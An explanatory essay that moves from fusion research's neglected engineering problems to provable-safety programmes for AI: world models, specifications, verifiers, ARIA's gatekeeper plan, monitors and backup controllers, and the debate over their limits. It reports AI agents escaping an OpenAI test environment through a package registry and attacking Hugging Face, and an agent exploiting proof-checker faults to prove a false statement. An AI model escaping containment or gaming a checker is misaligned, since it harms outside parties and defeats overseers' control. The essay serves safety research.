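Budget figures are harder to interpret. The tokamak received roughly 85% of the American fusion programme's budget in the late 1990s, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. That figure covers both tokamak engineering and plasma experiments, so it is better evidence of the programme's commitment to one type of machine than of how it divided its money between plasma and materials research.

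### Why the work waited

Until about 1970, researchers could reasonably say that they did not need blankets yet, because they did not know which device would work, or whether any would. After that, the argument applied to some problems much better than to others. The shape of a blanket depends on the machine around it, but a 14 MeV neutron does the same damage to steel whichever device produced it. Data on irradiated steel would have been useful for a tokamak, a stellarator or a laser plant.

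Lack of equipment is also only a partial explanation. Barton and Strehlow were right in 1962 that they had no suitable neutron source. But an accelerator can make suitable neutrons without a working fusion reactor, and American engineers were designing an accelerator for this purpose in the 1970s before the government cancelled it. Nobody can test a full-size blanket around a burning plasma, however, until someone has a burning plasma.

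Money clearly mattered. Stacey reported in 1999 that American fusion funding had fallen substantially, and the 2012 panel complained of a lack of resources. With a small budget, some work had to wait, but that doesn't explain why it was so often the work on materials and fuel.

One possible reason is that plasma physicists ran the laboratories, but the evidence for this is mixed. Johnson wrote the 1957 blanket report inside Princeton's stellarator project, Barton and Strehlow were in Oak Ridge's reactor chemistry division, and the government's fusion office supported the Wisconsin study. Engineers and chemists were present and were putting their concerns in writing, but staff lists would not show how much influence they had over budgets.

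The evidence better supports an explanation based on how researchers measured success. The outside panel that reviewed the American programme in 1965 said its immediate goal was to produce and contain dense, hot plasmas. A reply to critics published in Physics Today (1997) defended fusion research partly by citing its results in the theory of waves and turbulence, along with new instruments and better superconducting magnets. Stacey, while answering mostly engineering objections, compared fusion devices by how much their confinement still had to improve, a measure that excludes improvements to the wall. The tokamak needed about a 20-fold improvement, the stellarator 1,000-fold and several others 100,000-fold.

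The record therefore supports the view that before about 1970 researchers had good reason to put off these problems while they waited for confinement. After that, limited money went mainly to work that improved the figures by which people judged fusion, and that choice is largely why the test facilities were missing.

### Three kinds of downstream problem

A later problem may be unforeseen, foreseen but unfunded, or foreseen but impossible to test at the time. More money can help with an unfunded problem immediately. If a problem can't yet be tested, testing has to wait until another part of the programme succeeds, and the best anyone can do meanwhile is leave enough margin in the design to cope with bad results. The only way to prepare for unforeseen problems is to study complete systems early and see which problems appear.

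| Fusion problem | Written down by | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping liquid metal across a magnetic field | 1957 | foreseen, underfunded |
| Wall damage from 14 MeV neutrons | 1973 | foreseen, underfunded |
| Replacing radioactive walls | 1973 | foreseen, underfunded |
| Too small a margin in tritium breeding | 1986 | foreseen, untestable at full scale |
| Reliability of a complete blanket | 2012 | foreseen, untestable at full scale |
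| Tritium in the gas puffed at the plasma's edge | 2026 | not foreseen by most modellers |

The dates come from the studies described here, and earlier studies may exist. Some problems belong in more than one group. For example, the Wisconsin team foresaw that machines would have to replace the wall, but probably not how hard it would be to lift blanket segments out through narrow ports. Engineers could have built a full-size mock-up at any time without any neutrons, so this problem was mostly a matter of funding.

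If a programme waits too long to fund work on a problem, it can also run out of time to test solutions. A neutron source for testing materials, built in the 1980s, would have given designers decades to use its results. The IFMIF-DONES source may come too late for the designers of the European DEMO, and by then extra money will not help them.

Awareness of these problems was also uneven. The physicist Jassby remarks that people had considered most of fusion's drawbacks individually for decades but had apparently never compiled them, although UWMAK-I had put several of them in one report. A Belfer Center note on recent enthusiasm for commercial fusion raises the question of how many of today's optimists have thought about what continuous operation will do to the equipment. An investor who has only followed news about energy gain may still not know about a problem that specialists described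 in 1973.

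## What does a provable-safety programme promise, and what must be supplied to it?

Provable-safety programmes build on formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or machine always meets a written requirement. A proof can cover every possible run of a system, whereas a test covers only one. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and someone has to supply both that description and the requirement.

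### A tank that cannot overflow

A standard teaching example is a controller that sets the flow of water into or out of a tank. In the version used in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), the controller chooses a new flow once in every time interval. Let M be the tank's capacity, x the amount of water in it when the controller chooses, and T the longest time until the next choice. The controller may choose any flow f that satisfies

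f ≤ (M − x) / T

If a 100-litre tank contains 70 litres and the controller acts at least once every 10 seconds, the highest flow it may choose is 3 litres a second, which would fill the remaining 30 litres in 10 seconds.

To prove that the tank never overflows, an engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true however long the system runs. Here the invariant is that the tank holds no more than M. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe the three steps of such a proof:

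1. The invariant is true at the start. The engineer assumes that the tank does not start overfull.
2. Nothing the system does makes it false. After a time t, the tank holds x + f × t. Since t is at most T, this is at most x + (M − x), which is M. If f is negative, the tank drains.
3. The invariant rules out the bad outcome. An overflowing tank would have to hold more than M.

These few lines cover every sequence of choices the controller could make. No number of successful tests would do that, although a single overflow would show the system is unsafe.

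The proof also assumes that the sensor is exact, the valve delivers the chosen flow, the controller is never late, and no other water gets in. If the sensor reads 70 litres when the tank holds 75, the controller can choose 3 litres a second and the tank will reach 105. If the sensor is right but the controller takes 12 seconds instead of 10, a tank holding 70 litres will reach 106 at the same flow. In both cases the proof is still correct, but the real system doesn't meet its assumptions.

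An engineer can sometimes include such an error in the model. If the sensor may read up to e litres too low, the rule becomes f ≤ (M − x − e) / T, where x is now the reading. With e = 5, the maximum allowed flow falls to 2.5 litres a second, and the tank that holds 75 litres stops filling at exactly 100. But the engineer can only find e by testing sensors. Mitsch and Platzer warn in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" when a real system does not fit its model.

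The requirement can also be wrong. If the only requirement is that the tank never overflows, a controller that never lets any water in meets it. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) avoids this by requiring a pump to keep the level between a minimum and a maximum. But the rates of inflow and outflow are fixed in that proof, as they are in the tank example in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025), so neither model covers a town that draws more water on a hot day.

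Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

### World model, specification and verifier

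*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to AI systems in general. Its framework consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

In a provable-safety programme, the AI system is treated as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or bounds that score, and the system qualifies if the score is within agreed limits.

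If nobody knows the right probabilities, the world model can return a set of possibilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. A model for a self-driving car might assume that a pedestrian could move in any direction at up to running speed. This avoids having to predict what the pedestrian will do, but the car may have to drive very slowly to be safe in every case.

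They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay implicit | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | black-box simulator learned from data | the intuitions of a group of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
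| 3 | causal models fully audited by experts | handwritten formal rules for narrow properties | randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | models proved to agree with the laws of physics | formal rules with neural networks that recognise human concepts | automated search for failures, from outside the system |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | the same search, using the system's internal states |
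| 6 | | handwritten formal rules for broad safety properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

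Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 5 world model suits claims about a program's own output, such as the claim that it sorted a list correctly, but not claims about physical harm, because an action that is safe in one possible world can be dangerous in another.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at level 4 or 5. They think handwritten models may not be accurate enough for an AI system that deals directly with people, the economy or an ecosystem. AI would then have to write or learn the model, and that model would usually be at level 2 or 3. A single system can use models at different levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

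### What the guarantee covers

David Dalrymple, the lead author of that paper, also directs a British research programme on the subject. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the form of guarantee the programme wanted:

for every starting condition C in a set I, the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most p

People choose I, the starting conditions they consider plausible, and p, the risk they will accept. One example specification counts only harm that the AI system causes, so the verifier compares outcomes in the world model when the AI acts and when it does nothing. The probability of harm to someone who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below 1 in 10,000.

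This probability is calculated within the world model, so the real risk also depends on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most q at each step, and the proof covers n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ

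A controller that acts every ten seconds makes about 3.15 million choices a year. If q is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 4% chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99%, q would have to be about three in a billion. The real chance of a safe year could be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. Confirming such a low error rate by observation alone would take about 300 years of running one controller without an error.

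Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing n by approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They would also monitor it for signs that the model is wrong and keep a trusted backup system ready to take over.

### Why the AI that writes the proof need not be trusted

A proof certificate is a proof written out in enough detail for a simple program to check every step. For the tank, it would contain the invariant and the algebra for the three steps.

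Suppose an AI system designs a controller and supplies a proof that it meets its specification. A checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the result does not depend on how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is honest. Checkers can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of code. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the AI that wrote it.

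Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take two values, a proof 40 symbols long would have about 1.1 trillion candidates. If the prover could split the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols each, it would have to search only about 2.1 million.

Proof search is therefore the easiest part of a provable-safety programme to automate. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time, and the checker's result can be used for training. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop in which one model translates mathematical papers into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and both are trained on the successes. They add that a prover needs knowledge of only mathematics and computer science, which would limit its ability to do harm.

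AI can also propose world models and specifications, but a checker cannot determine whether they are right. Kang and Kim explain that a machine can check whether a conclusion follows from recorded data and definitions, but not whether the data and definitions represent the world correctly. If an AI proposes a model of a power grid, someone still has to compare the model with the real grid.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger proposal

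Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, contributed to the 2024 framework, but their own 2023 paper went further. They wanted powerful AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run only this code. Military drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would also need a proof of safety before acting. A global standard would make all this compulsory.

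They expected that most of these systems would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. Other AI systems would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues allow neural networks, and where a full proof is not achievable, they accept an upper limit on the probability of harm instead.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is probably the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a hostile AI might find out how. This is correct in principle for a completely described computer. But Kang and Kim note that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, far too many to check one by one. The proofs that a machine is safe might therefore all be too long to find,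 so the lack of a known proof does not mean there is a flaw. The argument also covers only what is in the formal description, which may leave out people or laboratories that the computer can affect.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, backed Dalrymple's programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The Next Web reported on the plan in April 2024. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits the gatekeeper could prove safe.

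In the plan, AI models would help experts write a world model and specification, and people would audit every change. A second group of AI models would search for proofs, and a training process would produce a controller that is easy to verify. The controller could go into service only after a checker accepted its certificate.

The plan also allowed for checks during operation. Before each action, the system would verify that a simple backup controller could still return everything to a safe state afterwards. If the system could not verify this in time, the backup would take over.

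Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a particular doubt:

| Technical area | Doubt | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | a tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | a simulated controller with proven safety limits that outperforms uncertified ones |
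| Applications | nobody would use such systems | an organisation using one in its normal operations |

The goal was a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. ARIA has since issued a second version of the plan, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be "known in principle", which excluded fields where scientists lacked a solid understanding or could not measure enough detail. Small changes in starting conditions also had to have limited effects. These were sensible choices for a first test, but success under them would provide little evidence about AI systems in less well-understood settings.

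### What the founding documents acknowledged

Tegmark and Omohundro divide creating proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that it meets the specification. They call the last two steps "really hard" and point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified only with enormous effort. Humans would still write the specification, with help from AI.

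They knew that some goals, such as "Don't harm humans", would be difficult to specify formally, but argued that work on provable safety was not premature because easier goals, such as keeping intruders out of computers, would already be valuable. They were more confident about world models, writing that people could precisely model physical, digital and social systems. Even so, they listed limiting the error when engineers describe a physical device as a computation as an open problem.

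Dalrymple and colleagues were much more explicit, writing that accurate world models, precise specifications and large-scale verification were all difficult. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They also replied to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

As a starting definition for specifications, they proposed that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal level and a different event would have led to a better one. Someone still has to decide what is normal and how good each outcome is. They called applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". They also warned that an easily measured substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises for it.

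The doubt about world models predates all these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The 2024 documents stated the other two problems plainly, and Dalrymple made real-world specification the first doubt his programme had to answer, though someone who read only the 2023 paper could have concluded that finding proofs was the main obstacle.

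### Four conditions for a safety proof

Kang and Kim give four further conditions that must hold for a deployed system to be safe once a verifier has accepted its safety proof.

The verifier must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Even widely used verifiers can fail to be sound. In 2026 developers fixed several faults in the core of Lean, a proof checker. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these faults to prove a false statement. A better prover can help by looking for such faults or by proving that a checker is correct. People can also run the same proof through a second, independent checker.

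The theory used for the proof (its axioms and rules) must be consistent. In an inconsistent theory, every statement has a proof, including "this tank never overflows". A better prover might discover a contradiction, but it cannot fully rule one out. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and a proof in a stronger theory relies on that theory being consistent too. In practice this is probably the least worrying condition, because mathematicians have studied the standard theories for a century and all proofs in them share the same risk.

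The mathematical definitions must match what people mean by safety. A prover can show that a controller meets the requirement "never overflow", but it can't show that the requirement is incomplete because the town also needs water. AI can help people find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise proposed specifications and produce cases where two versions differ, but people must then decide which version they want.

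The last condition is that the model must include everything the deployed system can do. Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through a package registry, a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had tested the environment, but its tests treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, when the agents could also use it to send requests to other computers. OpenAI had no proof that the environment was secure, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Someone would have had to examine the real registry to correct that assumption, because a better prover would not have done so.

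## Can the real world be specified well enough for a safety proof to hold?

A safety proof applies to a model of the world, so how much it protects depends on how accurately the model describes the place where the system runs. Engineers can spend years improving the proof without learning anything about the model's accuracy.

### Why a stronger proof may not help

Suppose a verifier has shown that the probability of some harm in the model is at most ε (epsilon). Suppose also that the real probability of that harm is higher than the model's by at most δ (delta). Then

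real probability ≤ model probability + δ ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the limit on the real risk is 0.001000001. A proof a thousand times stronger, with ε at one in a trillion, would lower that limit by only about one part in a million, while halving δ would cut it almost in half.

A δ of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, as in the earlier example of Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, and the controller acts every ten seconds, δ reaches one in a thousand in less than three hours.

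The real risk may be far below ε + δ, because many errors in a model do no harm. But justifying a lower figure requires evidence about δ, which has to come from observation. To be 95% confident that reality departs from the model in fewer than one trial in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a departure. For fewer than one in a billion, they need about three billion such trials.

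An error in the model can make the guarantee false only if the model understates the danger. Overstating the danger may make the system slow or expensive.

The value of δ also has to hold for the particular system people deploy. If an AI searches thousands of controllers for the one that looks safest in the model, it will tend to pick one for which the model is too optimistic. An attacker looks for such errors deliberately. Kang and Kim note that security engineers therefore can't assume that the model matches the system, whereas mathematicians can rely on their shared definitions.

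### Three gaps

A valid proof can fail to protect people because of a modelling gap, a specification gap or a deployment gap. The water tank from the previous section can illustrate all three.

A modelling gap occurs when the model omits something real, such as rain falling into the tank. A specification gap occurs when the formal requirement doesn't capture what people meant, as when it rules out an overflow but not an empty tank. A deployment gap occurs when the system in use differs from the modelled one, perhaps because a plumber has fitted a larger valve.

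δ can account for modelling and deployment gaps. It can't account for a specification gap, because ε and δ both refer to the harm as somebody wrote it down. If γ (gamma) is the probability of a harm that people care about but the specification leaves out, the limit on the real risk becomes ε + δ + γ.

Theorems about the limits of proof concern the verifier, which is a separate issue from specifying the world. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe action once the actions are complex enough. An action's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. But the theorem covers only proofs that an action is both safe and complex, and Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a fixed proof system cannot prove complexity above some limit. A verifier can still check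 whether an action obeys a simple rule, such as a speed limit, however complex the action is.

Kang and Kim also discuss Turing's result that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe, especially if they designed it with a proof in mind. Even a perfect verifier would only reduce ε.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 has long been the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. The phone then encrypts each packet of data using the key and a counter, and no counter value may repeat under the same key.

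*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) reports that researchers published proof sketches for the core of the WPA2 handshake in 2005 and judged it secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range could break WPA2's encryption without guessing the password.

Wireless messages sometimes get lost, so the standard lets the router resend a message. A phone that received the repeated message reinstalled the same key and reset the counter. It then encrypted new data with counter values it had already used, which let an attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

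The attack did not contradict the proofs, since the handshake had kept the key secret from the attacker. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* notes that researchers had verified only portions of the protocol. They had proofs for the handshake and for the encryption separately, but installing a key twice does damage when the two are combined, and they had no proof for the combination.

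That was a modelling gap, and some devices also had a deployment gap. A remark in the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. Some Linux and Android software apparently did so, and then installed an all-zero key when the repeated message arrived.

Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only informal arguments that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model, which included repeated messages, periodic key changes and a power-saving mode. It also let the attacker exploit repeated counter values, whereas earlier models had usually assumed that nobody could break the encryption without the key.

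The new model reproduced the attacks when the countermeasures were left out, and Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stayed secret once certain countermeasures were added. A better model can therefore close this kind of gap, but the researchers already knew from the attacks what an adequate model had to include. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and few people would have guessed that its power-saving mode mattered for security.

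### Sixteen bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such failures more systematically. A distributed system is software that runs on several computers, which must stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The team examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs.

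| Location of the bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code: communication | 5 | a server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece |
| Connecting code: saving and recovering data | 3 | an operating-system error left a recovery incomplete |
| Connecting code: limits on memory or message size | 3 | a server ran out of a type of memory that the proof had ignored |
| Specification | 2 | a check repeated the condition just before it, so it always passed |
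| Verification tools | 3 | a tool approved any program if the prover crashed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. Most were deployment gaps, because the connecting code did not behave as the proof assumed. The bug involving ignored memory was closer to a modelling gap. The three tool bugs fit none of the three gaps because they were faults in the verification process.

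One of the specification bugs led to a disagreement. IronFleet's servers carried out each command only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, did not, as they understood it, require this protection against duplicates. Experts disagreed about what the term meant, even though it is much more precise than "harm".

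The study is also good evidence for verification. The team spent more than eight months searching and found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In four ordinary distributed systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the ordinary systems were larger and had many more users. The location of the bugs is more informative, since the verified systems failed only where the proofs did not apply. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its connecting code.

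Sometimes a proof about software leaves out relevant hardware behavior. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory, so the time a program takes to read something can reveal what another program has been doing. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, cover how the kernel separates programs' data but not timing. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that use these timing differences to extract secrets from many common processors. No proof about the kernel's code could have ruled them out, because the proofs assumed that the processor was correct.

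### HACMS

The best evidence on the other side comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency. It used formal methods to build vehicle software without exploitable bugs. ARIA's revised programme thesis reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert teams on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

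The task suited formal methods because engineers could state precisely which programs were allowed to communicate, and most of what they had to model was other software. The attacks by a skilled team on the real machine also tested for modelling and deployment gaps, which the proofs could not do.

HACMS therefore shows that those gaps can be small enough for a proof to be useful against capable opponents. It does not show that a helicopter will land safely in a storm. Proving that would require a model of the weather, the rotor and the pilot. A stronger attacker might find a gap that these teams missed.

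### Dickson's argument

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that such successes would not extend to the AI threats that worry safety researchers most. His argument has five steps:

1. A proof applies to symbols and rules. When engineers apply it to a physical system, it covers only a simplified and uncertain description of that system.
2. The most serious threats involve human bodies, minds or societies, which nobody can model precisely. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.
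3. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data came to 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.
4. AI is likely to help with proofs but not, in time, with models and measurements. An AI at the level of a human expert would only add more workers to problems that experts have studied for decades. Waiting for a superhuman one would be too late.
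5. Nobody can easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door.

Dickson concluded that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against these threats in the near term, though it would remain useful for finding bugs in code. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified the design of its landing computer but had no proof about the landing itself.

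Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts the first step, that no model represents the world perfectly. She and Dickson disagree partly because they had different documents in mind. Dickson quoted Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 claim that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", and took them to be promising a zero failure rate. Ammann was defending the 2024 framework, which also allows a proved upper limit on the probability of harm.

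### Models that err on the side of caution

Ammann's main answer is that a safety model has to be true but does not have to be exact. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, the model only has to show that the temperature stays below 50, without predicting its exact value. Engineers therefore need only rough limits on the starting conditions. This weakens Dickson's second and third steps, which assume that a guarantee requires precise prediction.

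A cautious model can also give a range for a probability instead of a single value. Suppose a pump has between a 1% and a 3% chance of failing in a year, and a plant floods only if two such pumps fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is between 0.01% and 0.09%, and the verifier has to use the upper limit, 0.09%. If the engineers don't know whether the failures are independent, they must allow for a cause that stops both pumps at once, which raises the limit to 3%. The second guarantee is safer to rely on, but its limit is about 33 times higher.

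Ammann applies the same idea to Dickson's virus. She argues that nobody has to simulate a body to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. Scientists could check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

This would be far less work than simulating a body, but it still depends on reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. A cautious model is safe only if it includes every route that matters, so this approach only reduces the modelling gap.

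Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, suggests an easier requirement for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine makes nothing else, so the proof would not need a model of the human body. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a sequence that isn't on the list.

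### Monitoring and backup controllers

Ammann also relies on the monitoring and backup controllers that the 2024 framework includes. She gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved how large the error could be. A monitor could at least detect when the real ball stopped behaving like the simulated one.

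If monitoring catches a share c of the dangerous model errors in time, and the backup then works, the limit on the real risk becomes

ε + (1 − c) × δ

If δ is one in a thousand, a monitor that catches 90% of such errors lowers the limit to about one in ten thousand, which no improvement to ε could do.

A backup also makes the proof easier. In one version, the verifier only has to check two steps ahead to show that the backup could still recover the system. Dickson had objected that guarantees might cover only short periods, but a short period is enough here.

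Monitoring works only for errors that show up in the measurements before they cause harm. Repeated messages are normal on a Wi-Fi network, so a monitor looking for departures from the standard would probably have missed the 2017 attack. The backup also needs a correct model of what it can recover from.

### Narrow domains

Ammann would limit these methods to well-understood fields such as electricity grids, as the original Safeguarded AI plan did. Large groups of people are more predictable than individuals. If a million households use electricity independently, the random variation in their total use, as a percentage, is about a thousandth of one household's. Households stop being independent in a heatwave, when many of them turn on the air conditioning at once, so the model has to include the weather.

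She concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes AI systems able to discover and exploit new physics, since no existing world model would cover what they could do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 framework and turned down an offer to be a co-author. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he adds that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

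He also says that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the plan, because people whose guarantee depends on δ have good reason to watch for signs that δ is larger than they thought.

The complaint about scope is harder to answer. A grid controller with proven limits would be valuable, but it would not show that a company could safely release a general-purpose assistant. Ammann responds that many narrow applications, such as verified software, power grids and water supplies, could together limit the damage a hostile person or AI could do, even if nobody had proved anything about the AI itself.

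Dickson and Ammann both expect verified software to be useful, and neither expects a proof that a chatbot is safe. For cases of intermediate difficulty, such as biology and physical infrastructure, they disagree about whether a cautious model can include every important route to harm and still permit useful work. ARIA's programme, which runs until the end of 2027, has started with cybersecurity, where there is less of the physical world to model.

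Ammann answers Dickson's fifth step by proposing tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular system. ARIA still lists this as an open problem, because a regulator or customer needs good reason to believe that a proof belongs to the system they are looking at.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A perfect world model would show what an action leads to, but people would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept. ARIA's thesis treats this partly as a question for the social sciences. It calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate about acceptable risks and to combine their preferences when they disagree.

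Even a simple numerical limit involves several choices. One of the programme's earlier examples kept the probability of harm below 1 in 10,000. That is fairly strict if it applies to a whole year of operation, but if it applies to each decision, a controller that makes 3.15 million decisions a year could cause about 315 harmful events a year and still meet it. The limit also doesn't specify who bears the risk. A limit on total expected injuries could allow a grid controller to protect a city by cutting power to the same village every time.

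ARIA compares a system with doing nothing, and this choice of baseline can determine whether the system passes. The comparison stops engineers from blaming a controller for a storm. But if the grid would collapse without a controller, almost any controller looks harmless by comparison, including one that causes far more blackouts than the human operators it replaced.

Ammann makes the task easier by leaving most human preferences out of the safety specification. Engineers would list the states a system must never enter, such as a voltage above a certain level, and describe its goals separately. Voltage and temperature suit this approach because people can agree on how to measure them.

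Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables pieces of code and checks whether verification fails. In IronFleet it rediscovered the missing requirement about repeated commands, after an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts depending on the function. This works when the software already does something useful that the specification doesn't require. It can't reveal a harm that neither the programmers nor the people who wrote the specification thought of. An AI reviewer might, although AI systems also make mistakes when they write specifications.

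### Why deception is hard to define

Deceiving someone means, roughly, deliberately causing them to believe something false. A formal definition would need a model of what the listener believes, a record of what is true, and a way to determine the purpose of the system's statement. Engineers can measure a voltage directly, but they would have to infer a belief or a purpose.

Simpler rules would forbid some acceptable behavior and allow some harmful behavior. A rule that every statement must be true, for example, would forbid fiction and punish honest mistakes, but it would allow a genuine photograph from the wrong year to be presented so that people draw the wrong conclusion. Measuring harm against doing nothing creates another loophole, because a system that stayed silent about a danger it had detected would count as harmless.

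One way around the problem is to limit how much an AI can communicate. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit of information each time. A commenter on her reply goes further and suggests assuming that people are safe from manipulation below a certain number of bits.

Nobody knows that number, and a system could pass on extra information through its response time. The method also requires questions with exactly one correct answer. Some mathematical and engineering problems can be written that way, but a request for advice usually cannot.

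## What held verification back once AI could write proofs?

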